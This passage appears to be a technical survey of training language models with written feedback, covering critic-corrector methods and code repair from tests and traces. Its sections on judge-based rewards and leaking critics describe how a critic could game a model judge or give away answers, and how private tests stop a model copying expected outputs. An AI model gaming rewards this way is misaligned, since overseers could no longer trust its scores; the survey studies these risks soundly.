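p*(y′ | x) ∝ exp(β · R(y′ | x))

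Here R measures quality and β controls how strongly the distribution favors the best answers. Nobody can sample from p* directly, so the method samples from the process in steps 1 to 3, which has a different distribution, q. In principle, each sample should count in proportion to p*/q. Since q is too hard to compute, the researchers treat it as constant, arguing that good human feedback makes all the revisions about equally good. They also let β grow without limit, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring revision. The assumption about q is optimistic, since even the best of five revisions missed the main point of the comment more than 40% of the time.

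For the main experiment, annotators commented on 5,000 summaries and also wrote their own summaries of the same posts. The researchers trained GPT-3 on different versions of this data, and then asked people how often they preferred its summaries to human-written ones. They ran two evaluations with different sets of competing summaries:

| Source of the summary | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
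|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on the drafts | 27.3% | – |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 trained to comment on a draft and revise it | – | 26.1% |

Training on revisions did at least as well as training on human summaries, but the differences were within the margin of error. Surprisingly, training on unrevised drafts produced about half of the total gain in the first evaluation. With only 100 examples, training on revisions worked no better than training on drafts.

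Only the model in the last row was trained as a corrector. It received a draft and had to write both the comment and the revision, and it did clearly worse than the model that learned only to write summaries. The researchers suggest that the task was too hard for the model or needed more data.

Preferences were more effective than comments. A second model, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of summaries, picked the best of 64 summaries from the model that wrote the drafts. People preferred the selected summaries to human ones 45.1% of the time. The figure rose to 50.8% when the 64 candidates came from GPT-3 trained on the revisions, so GPT-3 seems to have learned something from the comments that the choices did not provide. The disadvantage is that the system has to write 64 summaries to deliver one.

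The method also worked for programming. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) introduced the code version. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen et al. report that it helped a 6.1-billion-parameter model solve more basic Python problems in a single attempt. The share solved rose by 10 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 26% to 36%. Another version of the paper gives the starting point as 22%. Both versions report that the method did better than training on repairs written by people.

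### Written comments against recordings and automated critics

Those experiments used models now several years old. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used current models to compare four sources of feedback. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling-Small, together generated 200 websites. Twenty-four people each tried to complete one task on each of 15 sites, watched recordings of their own sessions, and wrote comments on any problems. Google's Gemini 3.8 wrote critiques from the same recordings. A computer-use agent, which operates a website through its screen, attempted tasks and wrote its own critiques. A coding agent inspected the source code without running the site.

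As in the work of Scheurer and colleagues, the researchers prompted the corrector and trained only the generators. Gemini 3.8 Flash revised each site once for each source of feedback. A revised site alone does not show a generator how to build one from scratch, so the researchers traced each changed line to the step that had written it in the original coding sequence, and altered that step to produce the revised code. For each source of feedback, they then trained a separate copy of each generator on the altered sequences.

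The trained models built 14 new sites, and an agent attempted 184 tasks on them:

| Feedback used for training | Number of critiques | Tasks completed, Inkling | Tasks completed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.8% | 83.7% |
| People's written comments | 341 | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Recordings of people | 585 | 84.8% | 90.8% |
| Computer-use agent | 544 | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Code inspection | 2,979 | 71.7% | 83.2% |

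Recordings gave the best results for both generators. They also came first when people compared pairs of sites, although the margins were small enough to be due to chance. Written comments helped one generator and hurt the other.

The order was different when the researchers tested the revised sites directly, before any training. Code inspection helped most, raising the share of completed tasks from 81% to 86% for Inkling's sites and from 94% to 97% for Qwen's. Written comments raised Inkling's share by only two points and lowered Qwen's by one. Feedback that helps repair a particular site may therefore be poor training data for teaching a model to build new ones. A long list of faults in existing code might lead to many local repairs that don't teach the model much about what users need.

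This comparison does not show that people's comments are inferior. The sources supplied very different numbers of critiques, and Li and colleagues did not equalize them. An agent also judged whether tasks were complete, which may favor fixes for problems that stop an agent over those that annoy a person. Gemini wrote its critiques after watching recordings of the participants' sessions, so those critiques also draw on human evidence. It produced 585 critiques from the same sessions that yielded 341 comments from the participants, who therefore probably left some useful information out.

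### What people add, and what it costs

People can report what went wrong while they were using something and which problems mattered most. Critiques based on code inspection listed about 15 problems per site, of many kinds, while 44% of people's written comments were about either filters and sorting or the shopping cart and checkout. But the computer-use agent's critiques were almost as useful for training as those from the recordings. The benefit may therefore come more from trying to use the site, which a model can also do, than from human judgment.

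People also miss flaws. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries without help and in 78% when they could see eight critiques from a model. In summaries that other labelers had written to be misleading, they found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. If a corrector is trained only on human critiques, its training data may therefore include many drafts with flaws that nobody pointed out.

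Annotators' comments also vary more than researchers' own. In earlier work, Scheurer and colleagues wrote the feedback themselves, often describing what the ideal summary should contain. They could then find good revisions by measuring how closely each one resembled the feedback. When 31 annotators wrote the comments, this method did no better than choosing revisions at random.

Tayal and colleagues describe a range of training methods, from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce a judgment to a single number. Annotators took about 183 seconds to comment on a short summary, nearly as long as the 196 seconds they took to write a better one and about three times the 62 seconds they took to choose between two. The dataset and evaluations together cost $40,000.

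Critiques should save more time when outputs are long, since describing a fault in a website takes far less time than rebuilding the site. Li and colleagues offered each participant a $15 gift card for 15 sessions, or about a dollar for each recording and any comments on it. This price depends on ordinary users being able to judge the task. Tandon and colleagues point out that in specialized areas such as database queries, useful feedback has to come from experts.

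## How are critics and refiners trained to work together?

Expert comments are expensive and people overlook flaws, so researchers have also trained models to write critiques. Early critics learned to recognize a fixed list of errors. More recent critics are rewarded when the corrector's revision improves on the draft.

### Splitting the work on a step-by-step solution

In mathematics, a draft is often a chain of steps, and the two jobs separate cleanly. Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them loose, packs the rest in bags of four, and charges $5 a bag. How much do the bags bring in? The generator writes:

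1. 48 × 3/4 = 36 rolls sold loose
2. 36 ÷ 4 = 9 bags
3. 9 × $5 = $45

The critic reads the problem and the draft and writes, "Step 2 is the first mistake. It packs the rolls sold loose, but the bags hold the rolls left over." The corrector keeps step 1 and rewrites everything after it:

2. 48 − 36 = 12 rolls left
3. 12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags
4. 3 × $5 = $15

The critic can ignore the draft's third step, which is wrong only because it uses the result of the second.

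*REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) was an early system of this kind. A program inserted errors into correct equations, and the critic learned to describe each error with a template, such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect," where #0 is the first equation. For the baker's problem, the closest template would be "An operator is missing," so the corrector would still have to work out where the subtraction belongs.

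One model served as both generator and corrector. It first learned to write equations from a tenth of the training data. It then learned to repair them by minimizing −log p(z | x, z′, f), where z′ is a flawed equation, f is the feedback and z is the correct equation. During this training, the feedback came from an oracle that knew the correct equation. The trained critic replaced the oracle at test time. These are the results on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, with a critic and corrector of 220 million parameters each:

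| Setup | Correct equations |
|---|---|
| Generator trained without feedback | 34.1% |
| Trained with feedback, no critic at test time | 39.8% |
| Trained with feedback, trained critic at test time | 47.2% |
| Trained with feedback, oracle at test time | 66.0% |

After the researchers removed the critic, the model kept nearly six of the 13 points it had gained, so training with feedback also improved the equations it wrote unaided. The oracle's large lead suggests that the critic was the weaker of the two models, although the oracle could give three rounds of feedback and the critic only one.

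Paul and colleagues also replaced some of the training feedback with random comments. When more than three quarters of it was random, the corrector learned to ignore the critic. When all of it was accurate, the corrector learned to rely on the critic, and random comments at test time seriously harmed its performance. Making less than half of the training feedback random did not measurably lower accuracy.

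### Finding the place to restart

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy et al., 2024) compared two ways of rewriting a solution. A global corrector sees only the problem and the draft, and may start again from the beginning. A local corrector also sees a marker in front of the first faulty step, and keeps everything before the marker. The marker is the entire critique, so the local corrector gets no explanation of what is wrong with the step.

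To place the marker, the researchers needed a model that could judge an unfinished solution. They first tried one trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, but it scored unfinished solutions too low because it had learned what the generator usually gets wrong. For example, if the generator fails most division problems, this model gives a division problem a low score before the generator has made any mistake.

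They therefore trained a second model on different labels. The generator wrote eight continuations from each step of a draft, and a step counted as sound if at least one of its continuations reached the right answer. In the baker's problem, a continuation from step 1 can still reach $15, but one that accepts the nine bags in step 2 cannot, so step 2 gets the marker. They also used the continuations to train the local corrector. In each training pair, the draft was a failed continuation and the target was a successful one from the last sound step.

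With models of 13 billion parameters, the new labels raised accuracy at judging steps on GSM8K from 73% to 81%. The correctors then repaired these shares of the wrong drafts:

| Corrector | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|
| Global | 28.1% |
| Local, marker placed by the first model | 26.2% |
| Local, marker placed by the second model | 28.3% |
| Either global or local (second model) | 41.2% |

The error's location gave the local corrector almost no overall advantage. The markers were sometimes wrong, and a correct first step can still lead to a calculation that the model can't do, such as dividing by a fraction. A global corrector can try a different method. A local one does better when the draft is nearly finished and has a simple mistake at the end.

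The two correctors often fixed different drafts, so Havrilla and colleagues used both and had the first model choose among the draft and its two revisions. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. On GSM8K, this method beat choosing among three fresh solutions by up to nine points, so the gain did not come only from having more attempts.

Detection can also be a separate step when the draft is ordinary prose. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a small detector checks each sentence of a summary against the source document. For each sentence that fails, a critic identifies the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix. The corrector then receives all the critiques together so its edits fit with one another. GPT-4 wrote the critiques and revisions used for training.

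The separate detector mattered most for small models. In one test with a critic and corrector based on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), the system with a detector improved 17% of the summaries and made 1% worse. Without the detector, the critic also had to identify which sentences were wrong, and only 1% of the summaries improved. With GPT-4 as both critic and corrector, the system improved 25% of the summaries without a detector and 21% with one.

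### A small critic for a large corrector

The critics described so far learned from labeled errors. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) instead trained a critic on the results of its advice. The corrector was GPT-3, whose weights they could not change, and the critic had 770 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as GPT-3. They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to make critiques more likely if they led GPT-3 to better revisions.

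For everyday scripts and for summaries, the reward was the word overlap between GPT-3's revision and a reference text. A third task was to sort words alphabetically, with the reward

R = 1 − (word edits needed to correct the revised list) / (length of the longer list)

If the revision still lacks one of four words, R is 0.75. If GPT-3 adds the word in the right place, R is 1.

| Critique given to GPT-3 | Lists sorted correctly |
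|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 63.7% |
| From the critic after imitation only | 38.9% |
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| From the critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| Correct critique | 75.9% |

The critic trained only by imitation made answers worse, probably because of distribution shift, since a program had generated the errors in its training examples. Reinforcement learning fixed this, but on this task the critic was still hardly better than a fixed request to improve the answer. It helped more on the other two tasks. On the main measure of word overlap, it closed about a quarter of the gap between the fixed request and human critiques for scripts, and about a fifth for summaries.

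### Rewarding a critic for the revision

Word overlap is a crude reward, and programming tasks allow a better one. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called CTRL, which rewards a critic if the revised program passes its tests. Let R(y′) be 1 if revision y′ passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic q(f | x, y) maximizes

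J = E[R(y′)], with f sampled from q(f | x, y) and y′ from p(y′ | x, y, f)

Only the critic's weights changed. On difficult problems, few critiques lead to a correct program, so a new critic would seldom earn a reward. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They showed the model the test results while it wrote example critiques, then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the results. In the second phase, the critic wrote several critiques of each draft, the corrector revised the draft once for each, and GRPO compared the rewards.

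The critic and corrector both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The next table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, after one revision. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Critic | Problems solved | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained as a critic | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
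| After supervised fine-tuning | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the critic better at getting wrong programs fixed but worse at keeping correct ones intact, so the net gain was no larger than before. Reinforcement learning improved both. The trained critic outperformed GPT-4o here only because its feedback broke fewer correct programs. Fewer than one draft in 12 was correct, so the rates of breaking correct programs are based on few examples.

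The trained critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o, whose score on these problems rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and to 25.5% after five. When GPT-4o critiqued itself for five rounds, its score didn't change. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o scored lower after one round with the trained critic (33.4%) than after one round with the untrained version (35.4%).

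Tests can't score a summary or a conversation. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced them with a model that compares each revision with the draft. They call their method Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization. The reward, critique utility, is the probability that a revision made with critique f is better than the draft:

CU(f) = P(y′ is preferred to y) ≈ (1/M) Σ s(y′ⱼ, y)

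The score s is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the draft. The researchers sampled M = 5 revisions for each critique and judged each pair in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever text comes first. If four revisions win and one ties, the critique's utility is 0.9.

The ideal critic would adjust the original critic's probabilities p(f | x, y) according to utility:

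p*(f | x, y) = p(f | x, y) · exp(CU(f)/β) / Z

Here β controls how strongly utility counts, and Z is the average of exp(CU/β) over four sampled critiques. The change in the log probability of f under the new critic p_θ is log(p_θ/p), and its ideal value is CU(f)/β − log Z. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two, which makes critiques with above-average utility more likely. Unlike DPO, this method uses the size of each critique's utility as well as the critiques' ranking.

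The researchers compared this critic with one trained by DPO on critiques that a judge model had preferred. Averaged over five tasks and several generators, the two critics and their untrained starting point, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had these utilities according to GPT-4:

| Critic | Average utility (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.8 |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 |
| Trained on critique utility | 84.3 |

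People who compared the two trained critics preferred the utility-trained critic's critiques by only 38% to 29.5%, with the rest tied, but preferred the resulting revisions by 47.5% to 27%. The critic trained on preferred critiques often gave a thorough analysis with vague advice, while the utility-trained critic more often gave steps the corrector could follow.

### Why a critic needs a separate reward for judgment

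In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the critic must say whether a draft is correct as well as give advice. The researchers first tried three rewards based on whether the draft and revision were right:

| Draft | Revision | Revision reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
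| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the revision reward or the change reward, the critic became too cautious. It protected correct answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. The two results are unsurprisingly similar, because the two rewards differ only by a constant for any given draft. The correction reward is five times as large for fixing a wrong answer as for keeping a right one, and it led the critic to recommend more changes, including harmful ones.

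Under all three rewards, the critic became more helpful overall, but its verdicts improved on either correct drafts or incorrect ones and got worse on the other kind. The rewards depend on what the corrector does, so they don't reliably distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. If the critic wrongly rejects a correct answer of $15, the corrector may redo the problem and reach $15 again, and the critic then gets the full revision reward. If the critic correctly rejects an answer of $45 but the corrector makes another mistake, the critic gets no reward.

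Xi and colleagues therefore introduced a reward for the verdict itself:

r_dis = 1 if the critic's verdict on the draft is correct, and 0 otherwise

The first stage of training uses only this reward, so the critic learns to tell right from wrong before the corrector's behavior affects its score. The second stage uses

r = R(y′) + 0.2 · r_dis

with a penalty for moving too far from the critic produced by the first stage. This teaches the critic to give useful advice without losing its judgment. For Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, were:

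| Training of the critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic (first draft) | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, no verdict reward or penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The evidence is stronger for rewarding verdicts than for having two stages. A critic trained on the combined reward from the start came within a point of the full method's accuracy. The advantage over CTRL was larger on GSM8K, at 75.9% against 70.6%.

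The full method's benefits went beyond better verdicts. When the researchers told the system which drafts were wrong, so that the critic only had to give advice, the full method scored 53.3% on MATH and CTRL scored 50.2%. Learning to judge a solution may also help a critic explain what is wrong with it.

### Why better critiques may not help

A correct, detailed critique helps little if the corrector can't carry it out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and corrector fixed. They then replaced the corrector, keeping the draft and critique fixed.

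A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, rated the critiques without seeing the revisions. It separately rated adherence, or how far each revision made the requested changes. The benchmark's own evaluator measured the gain in quality from draft to revision. The table gives the change in each score, on a ten-point scale, when the larger model replaced the smaller one:

| What changed | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
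|---|---|---|---|
| **Critic, with the corrector fixed** | | | |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3-4B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3-8B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| 8B to 32B, for Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| 8B to 70B, for Llama-3.2-3B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| 8B to 70B, for Llama-3.1-8B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| **Corrector, with the critique fixed** | | | |
| Qwen3, 4B to 32B | fixed | +1.30 | +0.38 |
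| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | fixed | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama, 3B to 70B | fixed | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama, 8B to 70B | fixed | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics always wrote better-rated critiques, but correctors' adherence to them either barely changed or fell, and the gains were small. Larger correctors followed the same critiques much more closely and improved the drafts more, though some of that improvement may come simply from their being better writers.

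One task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its plot and themes. The 8-billion-parameter critic generated a few separate suggestions, such as adding a former rival, and the corrector made most of the changes. The 32-billion-parameter critic generated suggestions for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. This critique was rated higher than the smaller critic's, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the corrector made only isolated parts of the redesign, and adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

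### Training a critic for a particular corrector

Kim and colleagues designed a reward called TAISCORE, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score, to favor critiques that a particular corrector can use. The judge reads the task x, draft y, critique f and revision y′ together, and gives four scores:

- Validity: does the critique identify a real and important weakness, with specific advice?
- Adherence: does the revision follow the critique?
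- Targeted gain: does the revision improve the aspect that the critique addressed?
- Faithfulness: do the critique and revision still respect the original task?

The judge then gives an overall score T(x, y, f, y′) from 1 to 10, which is the only reward. The judge writes the four other scores first, so they can guide T, but no formula combines them. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, the corrector revises the draft once with each, and GRPO reinforces the critiques with the highest T.

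In the main experiments, the critic and the actor (the model that writes the drafts and revises them) both started as Qwen3-8B. Co-training alternated between them for three rounds:

1. The critic trained with GRPO on 2,000 tasks while the actor stayed fixed.
2. The actor revised new drafts using the updated critic's advice.
3. A judge that couldn't see the critiques selected revisions that were better than their drafts.
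4. The actor trained with DPO on 2,000 of these pairs, with the revision as the preferred output and the draft as the rejected one.

As the actor improves, it makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice, so the critic trains against the new actor in each round. The researchers compared this with single-stage training on the same total amount of data. The first column of scores below is for revisions made before any actor training. The second is for the trained actor's own answers, without a critic.

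| Source of critiques | Revisions, actor untrained | Answers, actor trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.33 (untrained) |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 73.82 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | 74.23 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 74.44 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | 75.11 | 75.96 |
| TAISCORE with co-training | – | 76.72 |

Co-training raised the WritingBench score by 4.39 points, from 72.33 to 76.72. The untrained critic accounts for 3.08 of those points, and the new reward and alternating rounds added the other 1.31. The reward's advantage is clearer in the revisions, where it nearly doubled the gain, from 1.49 points with the untrained critic to 2.78. Revision without any critique gained 0.97 points.

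The last column measures how well the actor writes, so it doesn't show whether the actor got better at using feedback to correct its outputs. As in the method of Scheurer and colleagues in the previous section, the actor is trained to write first drafts that match good revisions, but it isn't trained to revise from a critique.

How well a trained critic worked depended on the actor it was trained for. Critics trained for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-8B's final score to only 74.62 and 75.08. Both did worse than the untrained gpt-oss-120B, although a critic trained for Qwen3-8B itself did better.

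### Relying on a model as judge

CTRL and Critique-RL use tests or known answers, which are hard to satisfy with a superficial change. Critique utility and TAISCORE depend on a model's judgment, so if the judge favors longer answers or a certain style, a critic can earn rewards by recommending them. With TAISCORE, a persuasive critique could also cause the judge to treat an imaginary weakness as real and fixed by the revision.

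Yu and colleagues repeated their training with different judges of the revisions. Most of these judges, including the untrained critic itself, produced critics with utilities of 82 to 84. The least accurate judge produced the worst critic, but the most accurate one did not produce the best. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, although GPT-4 scored all the results and may share preferences with the other judges.

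Kim and colleagues checked their judge against Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. Both scored four critiques and revisions for each of 200 tasks. Their top choices matched on 89.5% of the tasks, though this counts any overlap between tied favorites as a match. When both preferred one candidate in a pair, they agreed 77.9% of the time. Human readers also supported the main result. On 50 writing tasks, the majority of three annotators preferred the co-trained actor's answer 36 times and the single-stage TAISCORE actor's answer five times, with eight ties and one case without a majority. The sample is small, but the annotators had no part in the training.

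### When the critic gives the solution away

A critic rewarded for the final answer can succeed simply by solving the problem itself. For the baker's draft, "The answer is $15" would earn the same reward as an explanation of the mistake in step 2. In CTRL, a critique containing a complete working program would earn full marks if the corrector copied it. Xie and colleagues found that revisions differed more from the drafts when guided by their critic (average similarity 0.31) than after self-critique (0.48). The critic may have been better at recommending a new approach, or it may have supplied more of the solution.

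The results with GPT-4o make it less likely that the refiner simply copies the critic's solutions. The critic was trained from a model that solved 7.9% of the CodeContests problems by itself, yet its feedback helped GPT-4o improve on its initial score of 20.6%. Training could also have made the critic better at solving problems, so a more direct check would be to have the trained critic solve the problems itself and compare its solutions with the revisions.

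Restricting the form of the critique can prevent this. The marker in *GLoRe* and most of the templates in *REFINER* cannot contain an answer, but they also leave out information that the corrector may need. *REFINER* reports cases where a correct but ambiguous comment led to another wrong equation. Kim and colleagues instead instructed the critic not to rewrite the response. None of the four TAISCORE criteria enforces that instruction, so a critique that dictated a better paragraph could score well on all of them.

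A user who only wants a correct answer may not care which model found it. Wadhwa and colleagues deliberately have the critic suggest a fix, which works well for a wrong date or name. Leakage is a bigger problem when a weaker critic has to supervise a stronger model, one of the uses Xi and colleagues have in mind. The critic has no correct answer to give away on problems it can't solve, and if it has learned to depend on giving away answers, it may have little useful advice.

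## How are models trained to repair code from errors and test results?

When a draft is a program, a compiler or a set of tests can supply the feedback. Developers can collect it for millions of drafts without paying annotators or training a critic, and they can use the same tests to reward the corrector.

### What an error, a test and a trace each reveal

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, discuss a problem about street lamps. A street runs from 0 to a given length, with lamps at certain positions. The program must find the smallest radius of light that leaves no part of the street dark. This is a version of their flawed solution with a typing mistake added:

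```
def min_radius(length, lamps):
    lamps.sort()
    d = length - lamps[-1]
    for i in range(1, len(lamps)):
        d = max(d, (lamps[i] - lamps[i-1]) / 2
    return d
```

Python can't run this and reports that a parenthesis on line 5 "was never closed". An error like this, which a compiler would report in other languages, gives a location and makes the repair almost obvious, but it doesn't show whether the method is right.

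With the parenthesis added, the program runs, so a test can check its answer. For a street of length 10 with lamps at 8 and 9, the program returns 1, but the correct answer is 8. The failing test gives an input that exposes the mistake, but it doesn't identify the faulty line.

An execution trace records the values of the variables as each line runs:

| Line | Calculation | Value of d |
|---|---|---|
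| 3 | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| 5 | the larger of 1 and (9 − 8) / 2 | 1 |
| 6 | return d | 1 |

The program measured the gap after the last lamp and half the gap between the lamps, but not the 8 units of street before the first lamp. Line 3 should be `d = max(lamps[0], length - lamps[-1])`. Nothing in the trace marks this omission, so the corrector has to find it by comparing the trace with the problem.

### Learning from broken programs

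The first neural correctors for code worked mainly on compiler errors. Yasunaga and Liang (2020) introduced one called DrRepair in *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback*. To make training data, they took working C++ programs from a programming contest site and damaged each one with one to five random changes, such as deleting a semicolon or changing a variable's type. They kept the versions that no longer compiled, which gave them about 1.5 million examples.

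DrRepair learned to predict the number k of the faulty line and its repaired text yₖ from a broken program x and a compiler message f, by minimizing −log p(k, yₖ | x, f). It had to predict the line because compilers often report a different one. In one example, the message pointed to line 9, but the fix belonged in line 5, which declared a variable as a single character instead of a string. On a standard set of C programs written by students, DrRepair's full repair rate was almost 23 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier system.

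Random damage differs from human error, which is a case of distribution shift. In Python code from GitHub, for instance, missing parentheses were about ten times as common inside other parentheses as elsewhere. Yasunaga and Liang (2021), in *Break-It-Fix-It*, therefore trained a corrector together with a second model, the breaker, which learned to make realistic mistakes. After initial training on random damage, they repeated four steps:

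1. The corrector tries to repair real broken code, and a parser (the program that checks syntax) confirms which repairs worked.
2. The breaker trains on these pairs in reverse, from good code to bad.
3. The breaker damages working programs, and the parser confirms that they are broken.
4. The corrector trains on the pairs from steps 1 and 3.

The corrector trained only on randomly damaged code repaired 62.0% of the test examples of real broken Python code. Two rounds of the procedure raised this to 90.5%, or to 88.6% without the breaker, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on real errors with confirmed repairs.

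A parser doesn't check whether a repaired program still does what its author intended. Deleting the faulty code might make the program parse, so Yasunaga and Liang counted a repair as successful only if it stayed within a small number of edits.

Later work turned to programs that run but give wrong results. *NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) gave a model execution traces and had it explain a program's behavior before repairing it, then trained it on the explanations that had led to correct repairs. This raised the share of programs that Google's PaLM 2 repaired by 26.1 percentage points on one set of basic Python problems and 14.3 on another. The trained model could also repair programs when it had no trace. *LeDex* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise trained models to explain and debug faulty code.

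Execution traces seem to help partly because models are bad at predicting them. *Debug like a Human* (2024), which studied prompting instead of training, found that information from running a program helped more than asking the model to predict how the program would run. For the open model StarCoder, the predicted runs produced no improvement on one benchmark.

### Reinforcement learning over several attempts

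These methods train the corrector on a fixed target. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the model write a program, read the test results and try again, and rewards it for the final outcome. It trains the model that writes and revises the code, whereas CTRL, in the previous section, uses tests to reward a separate critic.

Each problem has public tests, whose results the model may see, and private tests, which it never sees. If a program fails a public test, a message about the failure goes into the context along with the problem and all earlier attempts. For the street lamp problem, the message would give the input, the expected output of 8 and the actual output of 1, and ask the model to try again. If the program crashes, the message includes the error report. If it runs too long, the message notes that.

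The conversation ends when a program passes the public tests or after the third attempt. The reward is then

- +1 if the final program passes all public and private tests
- −1 if it fails any test
- −0.2 for each response without valid code

with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rewards for later attempts also count toward earlier ones. If the first program fails, the second response contains no valid code and the third program passes everything, the first attempt has a total reward of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. The update can therefore reinforce a failed attempt that leads to a good repair. Keeping some tests private prevents the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the messages into its program.

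The researchers used PPO to train Llama 3.1 on competitive programming problems from CodeContests. They compared up to three attempts with feedback against three programs written independently:

| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
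| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, revising a program from feedback worked little or no better than starting over. The untrained models often returned the same program again, even when the message pointed out an error. After training, they made larger changes and repaired more errors. The smaller model got worse at writing independent programs, so its overall improvement came entirely from using several attempts. (Parts of the paper give 38.0% instead of 40.1% for the larger model, which doesn't change the pattern.) Tests with unrelated feedback or none, covered in a later section, help show whether the model uses the messages or just tries something different.

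Supervised training did not help as much. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 313,639 successful conversations from the larger one, but neither improved on the test problems. They also trained a separate corrector on 1.48 million failed programs, each paired with a randomly chosen correct solution. The corrector and an 8-billion-parameter generator trained by reinforcement learning together solved 12.6% of the problems, compared with 16.0% for the single model trained over several attempts.

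### What can a model learn when every attempt fails?

Reinforcement learning has trouble with hard repairs. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that in 78% to 98% of GRPO updates on one set of repair problems, every attempt in the group received the same reward, so there was no reward gradient.

Their solution is to give each failed attempt a target. For every function in the training set, they keep a bank of programs that pass its tests. They compare a failed attempt y with each program b in the bank and choose the nearest:

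t = argmin d(y, b), over all b in the bank

The distance d counts the tokens that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced, ignoring comments, formatting and the names of local variables. A street-lamp program that overlooks the first gap would probably get a target that adds the missing check, not one that solves the problem by a different method. An attempt that passes is its own target. The loss is

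L = −mean of [Aᵢ · log p(yᵢ | x)] − mean of [log p(tᵢ | x)]

where Aᵢ is the attempt's reward minus its group's average, and log p is an average per token. When every attempt fails, the first term is zero, but the second still trains the model.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an offline version that needs no attempts during training. It simply pairs each buggy program in the training set with the nearest correct one. These are the shares of new bugs repaired:

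| Model | Before training | GRPO | Nearest program, offline | Nearest program, with new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 12.0% | 15.6% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 22.0% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 17.1% | 38.7% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 21.8% | 43.7% | 69.1% | 74.2% |

The offline version did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from having good targets rather than from reinforcement learning. Choosing the nearest program had a smaller effect. When the researchers sometimes substituted a more distant program from the bank, accuracy averaged over training fell by 4.3 points.

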